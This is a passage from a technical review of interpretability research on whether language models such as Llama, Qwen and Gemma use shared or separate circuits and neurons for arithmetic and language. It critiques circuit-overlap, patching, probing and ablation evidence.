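Kisako and colleagues give two replies to the suspicion that transfer between unlike tasks undermines their conclusion, the first of which concerns circuit size. Qwen3-8B showed the same broad separation with the top 5% of edges as with the top 2.5%. Under the 85% rule, its cross-task faithfulness fell, especially for the circuits for spelling out and writing in figures, and arithmetic separated more clearly from language.

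Their explanation is that at 2.5% the converting circuits contain extra edges that help with sums but aren't needed for converting. This is plausible, since those circuits already recover 98% or 99% of the gap on their own tasks. But the rule that removes the extra edges also makes the converting circuits smaller and the sum circuit larger, and a smaller circuit tends to transfer less regardless of which edges it contains, so the result is consistent with both explanations. The rule also changed some of the clusters, placing the spelling-out task next to word problems.

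The second reply is the rescoring on complete answers, which covered four tasks in Qwen3-8B. Parsing a sum, for example, was scored on "2 * 5" instead of "2". Faithfulness fell for most of the language circuits, with the largest drops for agreement, pronouns and categories. This widened the gap between them and the sum-parsing circuit. The sentence-parsing circuit was an exception.

This suggests that the high transfer onto parsing a sum came partly from lenient scoring, and it weakens the strongest-looking evidence against the ability reading. The check covered only one model, though, and the transfer of about 0.8 was in Llama-3.1-8B. Extracting circuits with the stricter score would have shown whether a better circuit for parsing a sum exists, and whether it shares anything with the circuit for sentences.

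### How much weight the results can bear

The biggest weakness is that the sum circuit misses part of the mechanism, and that part might be the one that overlaps with language. The circuit may be incomplete because it has to handle all nine combinations of plus, minus and times in two positions. Nikankin and colleagues used a separate circuit for each operator in Llama-3 8B, with faithfulness ranging from 0.90 (multiplication) to 0.98 (subtraction). Their test was easier, but the contrast is a reason to extract circuits for one operator at a time.

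Word problems were supposed to connect pure calculation with mathematical reasoning, but accuracies of 11% to 37% are too low for them to do that reliably. The word-problem circuit in Llama-3.1-8B recovers 0.92 of the model's gap on a task the model gets wrong nearly nine times in ten. The circuit may only track which numbers the story contains. That would explain why it does so well on bare sums, and the possibility weakens the earlier argument that word problems count against sentence form. Kisako and colleagues say the task is only a reference and not crucial to their question.

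They also list their reliance on one extraction method, EAP-IG, as a limitation. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one at a time and checks the effect of each removal by real patching. It tested both on copying a token from earlier in a sequence, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

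By contrast, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that attribution methods, which include EAP-IG, were among the best at locating circuits. They measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and took the area under the curve, so a method can do well overall but poorly at small sizes. Measuring faithfulness this way for every pair of tasks would remove much of the argument about cut-offs in the arithmetic study.

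Bayat Makou and colleagues also give a reason to trust the faithfulness scores over the IoU scores. In the copying task, they varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but each worked on the other's prompts. In all models above 70 million parameters, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that such a test can detect a real difference, they trained small models to use two separate rules, and the circuits in those models differed in both function and structure.

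Vocabulary alone can therefore lower IoU without changing what a circuit does. The near-zero scores of sum circuits on agreement and pronouns are stronger evidence than any of the IoU values, because they directly measure how well those circuits perform the tasks.

Each circuit comes from one extraction on one set of pairs, so the sampling error is also unknown. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits varied more between samples in Llama-3.2-1B than in the much smaller GPT-2 small, and the models here are larger still, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The agreement prompts come from 15 templates and the sums from one, so wording may add to the variation on the language side, as it did for Wu and colleagues.

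All the prompts are in English, and no language task contains a number. The comparison between calculating and converting shows that ability matters more than notation when every prompt contains numbers. In the comparison between sums and grammar, only the sums contain numbers, so some of the separation could come from the model handling number tokens differently from other words. An agreement task about quantities, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after "the 3 keys on the cabinet", would help to separate the effect of number tokens from that of arithmetic.

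## The same sum as symbols, words and code

In experiments by Kisako and colleagues, the circuits for sums in figures could also solve sums in number words, and vice versa. Both formats list the numbers and operators in order, so the model has little to work out before it calculates. It has more to work out in other formats. In "John has 25 cookies. Jane has 3 cookies. Together they have", no symbol stands for addition, and the model has to infer it from the story. In a line of Python, it may have to look up which number a variable holds. If a model used a separate mechanism for each format, it would have no single arithmetic circuit to compare with a grammar circuit, and the result of the control would depend on how researchers wrote the sums.

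### Neurons common to three formats

Naganna and colleagues looked for a common mechanism in three base Llama models (8, 3 and 1 billion parameters), which give the complete answer in one prediction whatever the format. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, for all four operators. They kept only problems that the model solved, 200 for each operator and format, and used half to find neurons and half to test those neurons.

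To see where the answer appears, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read it from the residual stream. At the last token of Llama-3-8B, accuracy passed 50% at layer 19 in all three formats and later peaked at 92% to 97%. In each of the two smaller models, accuracy also reached 50% at the same layer in every format. The researchers therefore searched only at the last token and, in Llama-3-8B, only from layer 16 onwards.

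The researchers searched separately for each format, in two steps. They first used attribution patching, the same kind of gradient estimate as EAP but applied to neurons, to narrow each layer to 2,000 candidates. They then patched those candidates one at a time with values from a corrupted prompt and kept the 200 with the largest average effect.

The IoU of the three formats' neuron lists peaked at 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then fell as the lists got longer. It should have risen steadily if the formats shared only a large pool of general-purpose neurons. Naganna and colleagues conclude that a compact core serves every format and that lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the three formats shared 784 neurons. If that count comes from the full lists of 200 per layer, about a quarter of each format's neurons were common to all three, whereas three random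 lists of that length would share fewer than one.

The researchers then replaced the activation of every MLP neuron from layer 16 onwards, except the shared ones, with its average. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer brought performance close to the full model's. Performance on multiplication and division recovered more gradually as more neurons were kept. Replacing only the shared neurons quickly damaged the calculation, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

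In both tests, all the attention heads and the first 16 layers ran normally. The shared neurons are therefore sufficient only if the rest of the model has already processed the problem and moved the numbers to the last token. The score also slightly overstates their contribution, because a score of zero corresponds to a model with everything averaged, including attention. The gap between shared and random neurons is a better measure of that contribution than the score.

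### Repairing a failed sum

Models often solve a calculation in one format and fail it in another. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of the possible multiplications in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems. Naganna and colleagues used such cases to ask whether a model fails because it uses the wrong circuit or because it uses the right one badly.

Suppose the model answers 282 when 47 × 6 is written in Python, but 272 when it is written in symbols. The researchers record the shared neurons' activations at the last token of the solved prompt, then overwrite the same neurons with those values while running the failed prompt. They did this for up to 600 pairs of prompts in each direction. When the failed prompt was in symbols, overwriting about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of multiplications. It corrected about 90% of divisions when the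 solved prompt was a word problem, but results were less consistent when the solved prompt was code.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from different activation states of one shared circuit. However, the repair could also work if the two formats calculated in entirely different ways and shared only the stage that turns a result into a token. The patched neurons run from layer 16 to the end of the model, and the answer is already readable from layer 19. In the solved run, many of the later neurons may be active because 282 is already in the residual stream, and may only raise the score of the token "282". Copying their values into the failed run would then produce 282 regardless of how that run had been calculating.

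Overwriting random neurons corrected almost no errors, so overwriting just any few hundred neurons doesn't help. The shared neurons may still carry the answer, since the researchers chose them for their effect on it.

The mismatched control uses values from a solved prompt with different numbers, such as 31 × 8. If those values don't repair 47 × 6, the matched values do more than put the model into a better state for arithmetic. But both explanations predict this failure. Neurons carrying a finished answer would push the model toward 248, and neurons taking part in a shared calculation would supply partial results for the wrong problem. Naganna and colleagues define this control, but their description of the results compares the matched swaps only with the random ones.

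A stricter test would patch only layers 16 to 18, before the answer is readable, and check whether the later layers finish the sum correctly. Researchers could also patch neurons that are important for the solved format but not on the shared list. If this corrected as many errors as patching the shared neurons, the repair would not depend on the neurons being shared.

The test that kept only the shared neurons is better evidence of a shared calculation. It disabled all the other late MLP neurons, so in all three formats the shared ones had to do whatever calculation MLP layers do from layer 16 onwards. Earlier layers may still have contributed, because part of the calculation could have happened there even if a classifier can't read the complete answer.

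### Labels that depend on the answer

Naganna and colleagues also labeled the shared neurons separately for each format, using the heuristic types from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, such as neurons that fire for results in a certain range. A neuron can have several labels, and it is an exact match if it has the same set in all three formats.

| Operator (Llama-3-8B) | Exact matches | Exact matches with shuffled labels | Average overlap of labels between two formats |
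|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.67 |

The average exact match is 30.6%, far above chance, so the shared neurons behave similarly across formats. The looser measure gives weaker evidence for multiplication, because shuffled labels already overlap by 0.57.

Some of this agreement comes from the method itself. The researchers label a neuron by result partly by which answer tokens its output promotes. A neuron's output weights are the same for every prompt, so its labels are likely to be similar even if different things activate it. Shuffling labels among neurons removes this effect from the chance level but not from the observed agreement.

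For addition, between 75% and 81% of the labels in each format concern the result, and the rest concern one or both of the numbers being added. A neuron that responds to the result could be calculating it from the two numbers, as the heuristic account proposes, or reading a result that earlier layers produced. The labels don't show which it is doing, though reading an earlier result becomes more likely in later layers.

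*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that different calculations can lead to a similar late state. The team studied Gemma4-12B-it, a model that accepts text and images, on arithmetic problems with the same answer, such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39. At the last token in layer 43 of 48, they learned 22 directions in the residual stream along which swapping values between two prompts tends to swap the answers. Directions learned on one operation recovered an average of 77% of the effect on the other when both were text or both were images. Because the late state works for both addition and subtraction, it describes the result more than the way the model reached it.

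### Reading a problem and calculating it

Attention brings the numbers to the last token. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), one of the two numbers often temporarily became the model's top prediction after an attention step, but never after an MLP step. Comparing late neurons therefore can't show whether the model moves the numbers differently for different formats.

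Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied this delivery by asking how little exchange between tokens a model needs. They built a restricted version of Llama-3-8B for sums such as A + B + C:

- Up to layer 14, no token knows which numbers are elsewhere in the prompt. The researchers replace each token's state with its average over many sums that have the same token in that position but different numbers around it.
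- In layers 15 and 16, the last token can attend to every other token.
- From layer 17, it can attend only to itself and the start of the text.

This version solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. Even in layers 15 and 16, most attention heads were unnecessary, and accuracy was still 95.5% after the researchers removed 59 of the 64. Three of the heads that mattered attended to the first, second and third number respectively.

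They then tried the same restrictions, unchanged, on two-number sums in other wordings.

| Prompt | Full model, addition | Share of correct answers kept, addition | Share kept, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B = | 96% | 85% | 99% |
| The sum of A and B is | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What is the sum of A and B? Answer: | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| If you add A to B, you will get | 100% | 100% | 91% |
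| John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have | 100% | 0.5% | 2% |
| a = A; b = B; print(a + b) # should print | 100% | 0.1% | 2% |

(The subtraction prompts are similar but ask for a difference.) The full model solved nearly all the problems in every wording, so the restrictions caused the failures on stories and code. The restricted model did as well on "The sum of A and B is" as on any other prompt, so phrasing a problem in words doesn't by itself cause failures.

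Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that stories and code need extra components for understanding the text or program. But if they averaged over these prompts as they did over bare sums, only the numbers varied, and the last token should still have carried the information that the problem was an addition. The difficulty may instead come from how the numbers move between tokens. In the Python prompt, the "a" inside the print statement probably picks up its value from the start of the line, and this kind of transfer is blocked in the first 14 layers. A number in a story may similarly pass through the word "cookies" or the name of its owner.

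None of this conflicts with the finding of shared neurons. If the numbers never reached the last token in a usable form, the test can't show what that token would have done with them. Naganna and colleagues found the common neurons with attention intact. When Mamidanna and colleagues restricted attention, they found that the formats differ before those neurons act.

The routing also varies between models. In GPT-J and Pythia, the last token needed seven or eight layers to collect the numbers, and the best restricted versions kept only about 62% to 65% of correct additions. The evidence for shared neurons comes only from Llama models.

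### From a story to an operator

With a story problem, the model also has to work out which operation to use. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models could turn a problem into an expression such as 36 + 47 and whether they could calculate the expression. It used instruction-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models and two sets of school problems. When the models didn't write out any steps, they were better at producing the expression than at calculating it. When four of the models wrote out their reasoning, accuracy rose by an average of 59 points on calculation, but by only 18 points on producing an expression from a problem with numbers and 7 points when letters replaced the numbers.

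This may partly explain why models did poorly on word problems in the study by Kisako and colleagues. The models had to answer immediately, and they may have understood many of the stories but been unable to do several steps of arithmetic in one prediction.

Cheng and colleagues used one- and two-step problems to find where the two abilities appear inside Llama-3 8B. In one set of story pairs, the numbers were the same but the verbs differed, such as "buys" for addition and "eats" for subtraction. Patching began to restore the right answer at about layer 13, where attention brings the operator to the last token. In the other set, the logic was the same but the numbers differed. For these pairs, attention mattered most in layers 15 and 16, where the numbers arrive, and MLP layers mattered most at layer 18.

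The researchers then patched the last token's state from one story into another. Suppose the first story means 5 + 3 and the second means 11 − 7. Patching at layers 13 and 14 made the model more likely to answer 18, which is 11 + 7, so the patch carried the addition but not the numbers. From layer 15, it also carried the numbers, and the model favored the first story's answer, 8.

A story with letters had a similar effect. Replacing the model's state at around these layers with its state from a letter story whose answer was x − y could make it answer 2 to a story that meant 5 + 3. The effect was nearly the same whether the two stories were closely matched or unrelated. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model represents the operation independently of the story's wording and of whether it uses letters or numbers.

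All their prompts were stories, so the experiment doesn't show that "+" in a bare sum or in Python leads to the same representation. But the layers agree well with the other results on 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models. The operator is in place by about layer 14, the numbers arrive at layers 15 and 16, and the complete answer is readable from layer 19. The search by Naganna and colleagues began at layer 16, after most of the reading and routing.

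### Other languages

Number words in other languages change the vocabulary of a sum but not its structure. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models from six families the same 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The corrupted prompts swapped plus and minus but kept the numbers. For each format, the researchers selected the 1% of MLP units with the highest attribution scores at the last token.

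| Format | Median accuracy | Average IoU with the circuit for figures |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of this size would have an IoU of about 0.005, so the circuits overlap far more than chance would predict, but much less than one might expect for the same sums. One reason may be that the answers were in different formats. A worked example in the same format preceded each sum, so the models probably answered in words when the sum was in words, and different late units may raise the scores of "sixty-six", "sesenta" and "66".

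The low accuracy is another reason. In most combinations of model and format, the models relied more on the circuit for figures when they solved a problem in words than when they failed it. The median correlation with correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. When the models hardly used that circuit, they almost always failed, but using it didn't guarantee success. De Varda and colleagues checked the result by patching the circuit's units, and the correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations.

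Naganna and colleagues searched for shared neurons in Llama using only problems the model had solved, where it was probably most likely to use the same neurons across formats. The overlap they found is therefore what the formats share when the model answers correctly. Including failures would probably reduce the overlap, and might show that some failures come from a different circuit.

Earlier work found signs of a shared representation but did not test its causal role. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), a Llama-3 model's representations of sums written in numerals resembled those of the same sums in English words. Just before the model predicted a numeral, its intermediate representations passed through the region that English number words occupy.

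### Sums as images

Models that accept images allow a larger change of format, since a picture of "56 + 14" contains no text tokens for the numbers. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared text and image versions of five tasks, including two-number arithmetic, in three such models. Qwen2-7B-VL solved 99% of the sums as text and 68% as images.

The researchers divided each circuit by position in the prompt. Averaged across models and tasks, the two versions shared almost no attention heads or neurons at the positions holding the text or image. The corrected IoU was 12% at the question, although its wording was identical in both versions, and 38% at the last token. The researchers then swapped these parts between the two circuits. Swapping the question parts or the answer parts had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the parts that read the text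 or image reduced it to the level of random components. The two versions therefore used mostly different components for the question and the answer, but those components had largely the same function.

Image representations came to resemble those of the matching text only in later layers, after the tokens following the image had already collected information from it. When the same team copied these late representations back into earlier layers, accuracy on images rose enough to close about a third of the gap with text. This fits the idea that many failures begin when the model reads the input. The same treatment helped text less in most settings, so the extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

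A single traced example in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a similar layout. When the model saw an unfinished equation, features for numerals were active in the lower layers and features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers. The researchers suspect that the calculation happens in the middle and upper layers but did not test this on the example.

Juan and colleagues found that text and images lead to related but not identical late states in Gemma4-12B-it. When the operation was the same, directions learned on one format recovered only 53% of the effect on the other. After the researchers rotated and rescaled the directions, they recovered 91%. The model seems to arrange numbers in the same pattern for both formats, but along different directions in the residual stream. Counting shared units could easily miss this similarity.

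The late state also encodes more than the next digit. Gemma4 writes numbers one digit at a time, so the two formats might have looked alike only because both were about to produce the same digit. But 13 of the 22 directions encode the number without directly affecting which digit comes next. When two numbers began with the same digit, swapping their values along these 13 directions left that digit unchanged and produced the other number's second digit in 78% of cases. The late similarity therefore reflects more than the next digit, but it still concerns the answer rather than how the model calculates it.

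### What this means for measuring overlap

The evidence favours an account in which language models read different formats in different ways, move the numbers along partly different routes, and use shared components for much of the processing in late layers. If this is right, the overlap between two formats depends on which layers researchers count.

Suppose two formats each have a circuit of 100 components, 60 for reading and routing and 40 for calculating and producing the answer. If the circuits share 6 of the 60 and 30 of the 40, the IoU is 0.05 for the early part, 0.60 for the late part and 0.22 for the whole circuit. A study of late neurons and a study of whole circuits could therefore correctly report very different overlaps for the same model.

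The choice of layers would also affect a comparison between sums and grammar, but in the opposite direction. Late components tend to promote particular answers, and a sum ends in a number while an agreement prompt ends in a verb. Counting only late components would therefore make the formats of a sum look more alike and sums look less like grammar, and both effects would favour the view that ability determines the circuit. Whole-circuit comparisons, such as those by Kisako and colleagues, avoid this bias but combine all the stages, so the stage with the most edges influences the result most.

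The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which stages of the computation researchers find. Cheng and colleagues found the layers that handle the operator by changing the verb in a story, and the layers that handle the numbers by changing the numbers. Kisako and colleagues used word-problem pairs that differ only in their numbers, so much of the work of deciding which operation the story calls for should cancel out, leaving a circuit mainly for routing and calculation. That may be another reason why their word-problem circuit did so well on bare sums and so poorly on agreement. Pairs that differ only in the verb would better test whether understanding a story uses the same edges as grammar.

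Bare sums need the least reading, so a circuit found on them may leave out most of what a model does with a story or a program. Comparisons of late neurons also need a task that ends in a number without any calculation. Stolfo and colleagues used one in which the model only had to find a number in the prompt. The overlap in neurons between this task and arithmetic was less than half the overlap between arithmetic in digits and in number words. Naganna and colleagues compared three formats that all end in a numeral, so without a task like that, it isn't clear how many of the shared neurons calculate and how many only help the model output a number.

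## Tests of the separation that do not compare circuits

Circuits found with matched prompts leave out most of what all sums, or all sentences, have in common, but two other methods keep it. In one, researchers test whether the vectors a model produces for sums and for ordinary text lie in different regions. In the other, they remove the units that respond most to sentences and measure the damage.

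### Where sums lie among a model's vectors

Kisako and colleagues (2025) ran six kinds of text through instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then recorded the last token's vector at every layer.

| Text | Number | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in five languages | 500 | How do you view the nature of the world we live in? | language |
| Questions with a numerical answer | 200 | What is the atomic number of hydrogen? | language |
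| Sums in figures | 100 | 3*1-2=? | arithmetic |
| Sums in words (English and Chinese) | 200 | three times one minus two equals? | arithmetic |
| Questions with a sum attached | 200 | {the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=? | tested separately |
| School word problems | not stated | a story about bolts of fabric | tested separately |

A linear classifier, which uses a flat boundary to separate two classes, was trained on four fifths of the language and arithmetic texts and tested on the rest. It was 100% accurate at every layer except the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

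They also measured how far apart the groups lie using the generalized discrimination value, which compares the distances within two groups with the distances between them. A value of 0 means complete overlap, and −1 already means strong separation. The values were negative for most pairs of language and arithmetic texts in most layers.

In this study, the classifier grouped sums in words with arithmetic, but partly because the researchers had labeled them that way in training. The classifier could also separate sums in words from sums in figures with 100% accuracy, and ordinary text from questions with numerical answers. If every set can be separated from every other, perfect accuracy doesn't show which sets belong together. The distances between sets are better evidence that sums in words belong with arithmetic. Sums in words lay about as far from ordinary text as sums in figures did, although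 they look much more like ordinary text.

A stricter test would leave the sums in words out of the classifier's training and then check which side it puts them on. The researchers did this with the last two kinds of text in the table. Both require calculation, but the classifier put them on the language side at every layer, and each formed its own cluster. The researchers conclude that models have many arithmetic regions for different task formats, not a universal one.

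The models saw ordinary text without an instruction, while every other text followed an instruction to answer with numbers alone. Some of the distance between ordinary text and sums may therefore come from the instruction. Comparing the sums with the questions that have numerical answers avoids this problem because both followed the same instruction, and the classifier still separated them.

The other feature is the classifier's failure at the embedding layer, which the researchers argue rules out a mere difference in tokens. But they recorded only the last token, which in most of the texts was a question mark. Before the first layer, the vector for a question mark is the same whatever came before it, so no classifier could have told those texts apart. After the first layer, attention could have copied in information about earlier tokens, so a classifier could succeed by detecting digits,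 or words such as "minus" and "equals".

### Separate regions, same computation

A model could use the same parts for calculation and language even if its vectors for the two separated perfectly. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first records whether a sum is written in figures (5) or in words (−5), and the second holds the result. The vectors for 25 + 3 are then (5, 28) and (−5, 28). A classifier can separate the two formats perfectly using the first entry. But a neuron that uses only the second entry receives 28 both times, so it can serve both formats.

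Vectors that lie close together can also need different processing. In another test, the vectors for sentences with shuffled words lay close to those for the intact sentences, and both lay far from the vectors for sums. The gap between shuffled and intact sentences widened only gradually over the layers. The "language region" therefore covers text made of ordinary words, grammatical or not.

In a 2026 circuit study, Kisako and colleagues found that the circuits for sums in words and for word problems usually did about as well on sums in figures as the circuit for sums in figures did. The classifier in their 2025 study had perfectly separated sums in words from sums in figures and had placed word problems with language. Only Llama-3.1 8B appears in both studies, so differences between models could explain part of the contrast. The two findings are compatible in any case, because a model can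 represent the format of a sum while using the same edges to calculate.

In the earlier paper, Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only geometry. They write that if language and arithmetic are separate, researchers should be able to damage a model's fluency without damaging its reasoning, or the reverse.

### Removing the units that respond to sentences

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied to language models the localizer that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network. They gave each model the same material, 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 nonwords. They defined a unit as one entry of the residual stream after one layer, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. For each unit, they compared the size of its activation on sentences and on nonwords, then ranked the units by how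 reliably the activation was larger on sentences.

They then set the top 0.125% to 1% of units to zero (about 164 to 1,310 units in Llama-3) and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random units. They tested grammar with SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and broader language understanding with GLUE. The scores are averages over the ten models they tested.

| Test | Intact model | Top 0.125% of language units removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
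|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 62.8 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 71.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

Removing 1% of the units destroyed most of the grammatical ability measured by BLiMP, on which guessing would score 50. The effect varied between models. Removing the top 0.125% did not lower Llama-3.1 8B's score on SyntaxGym, but it lowered Gemma 2B's from 80 to 38. The selected units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic equations or computer code, as the human language network does.

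For mathematics, AlKhamissi and colleagues used a different contrast, between hard and easy sums. Neuroscientists often use this contrast to find the brain's multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that becomes more active as tasks get harder. The hard set had 100 sums with numbers from 100 to 200, and the easy set had 100 sums with numbers from 1 to 20. The researchers removed the 1% of units that responded most to the hard sums and tested ten models on 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions.

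Only three models showed the expected pattern, in which removing these units lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, especially on difficult questions. Phi-3.5-mini had the clearest drop, from 40.3% to 32.1%, compared with 41.6% after random removal. Llama-3.1 8B scored 35.7% without the selected units and 36.0% without random ones. Several models also started close to the 25% they would get by guessing, which left little room for a drop.

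Contrasting hard sums with easy ones is a poor way to find arithmetic units because both require addition. The contrast may miss a unit that adds in both cases, and it would pick out a unit that merely responds to large numbers.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with two of the same researchers, was more negative. It tested 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Removing the top 1% of units selected with hard sums hurt mathematics no more than removing random units or the least activated ones. On the text-only mathematics test, removing the least activated units did the most damage. Removing the units selected with hard sums also hurt performance on stories about people's false beliefs more than removing the units selected with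 such stories did. This localizer has therefore not isolated a part of the model specific to mathematics.

### The outlier objection

The language result is much stronger, but Hanna and colleagues doubt that it reveals a language network. Besides the general problem with zeroing, they object to how the localizer selects units. They argue that methods based on activation differences tend to pick out a few outlier neurons because their activations are so large, up to 20 times those of others in the same layer. Models depend on these neurons so heavily that even storing their values with less precision ruins performance. Zeroing them could therefore damage a model's grammar along with its other abilities.

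The argument about size is weaker than it looks, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic:

t = (mean on sentences − mean on nonwords) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activation in the two conditions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. Scaling up all of a unit's activations doesn't change t, so large activations alone don't move a unit up the list. Suppose a unit averages 1.0 on sentences and 0.8 on nonwords, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both. With 240 stimuli of each kind, t is about 5.5. An outlier unit with activations 20 times as large would average 20 and 16 with a standard deviation of 8, and its t would also be about 5.5.

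An outlier could still reach the top if it responded reliably to some difference between sentences and nonwords, such as how common the tokens are. Zeroing it would then do great damage for reasons unrelated to language. Random removal would seldom show this, because a random 1% of units contains any given outlier only one time in a hundred. In Gemma 2B, however, removing a random 0.5% of units lowered the SyntaxGym score by less than a point, while removing a random 1% lowered it by 14 points on average over three draws. A single draw that included a critical unit could have caused the larger drop.

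*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* partly addresses the concern that the ranking method selects outliers whatever the contrast. It used the same method to find units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and added a control that compared two arbitrarily labeled groups of grammatical sentences. If the method were selecting outliers, two halves of the control data should have produced much the same units, but they shared only 1.03%, compared with 63% to 95% for the real contrasts. Removing the units found with the real contrasts lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect was also larger than for random units when the researchers replaced activations with their means instead of zeros.

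This answers the claim that size drives the selection, at least for grammar. Some outliers may still respond to real differences between sentences and nonwords, which are far less alike than two versions of one sentence. The damage from removing these units ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek 7B to 20.9 in Gemma-3 4B, so the effect is clear in only some models.

### Larger models and a different way of choosing neurons

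Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected neurons by attribution patching on matched prompts, as circuit researchers do, rather than by the localizer's ranking. For each of 46 tasks, they took the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters, far more than those in the main circuit studies.

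They then set the selected neurons to the values those neurons take on the matched prompt with a different answer, and ran the model on the other tasks. Changing neurons chosen for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5% on tasks from the other domains. Changing formal reasoning neurons lowered accuracy by 32.0% within their domain and 3.0% outside it. Removing language neurons introduced grammatical errors into the models' output but left the reasoning largely intact. Kisako and colleagues had asked for this kind of demonstration in 2025.

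Swapping values between matched prompts makes some of this selectivity easy to get, because the swap doesn't disturb a neuron that responds the same way to the words of a physics question in both prompts. But Han and colleagues got similar results with means and zeros, which do disrupt such a neuron, so zeroing doesn't seem to create the pattern. This result is not a direct defence of the sentence localizer, since the neurons were selected by a different method and sit inside MLP layers, where zeroing one doesn't erase an entry of the running total.

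Han and colleagues also tested GPT-2, which performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons still separated language from everything else, but they did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the finer divisions depend on the ability to solve the tasks. By the same reasoning, the division between language and the rest does not depend on that ability. It could come from differences in the prompts, so it is weak evidence that a model calculates with separate machinery.

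### What the other methods can reach

Researchers can measure the geometry of a model's representations on any text, including the 500 passages in five languages, which have no matched pairs for a circuit method to use. These measurements also identify the layer at which the model first distinguishes sums from other text. But only an intervention can show that the model uses the distinction, and circuit methods also trace the connections through which it does so.

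The sentence localizer finds units that respond to sentences in general, and it allows a direct comparison with people. The selected units predicted activity in the human language network better than random units, at least when the researchers used only a small share of units. But removing the units tests only whether they are necessary, while a circuit must also be sufficient.

Sums written without words could improve the localizer experiment. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that a model without its language units can't do any task posed verbally, which they see as unavoidable because language is a model's only input. A prompt such as "25 + 3 =" contains no sentence to understand. If a model without these units lost its grammar but still answered 28, general damage from outliers would be an unlikely explanation for the loss. If it also failed the sum, the units might be needed for both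 abilities, or the model might be broken.
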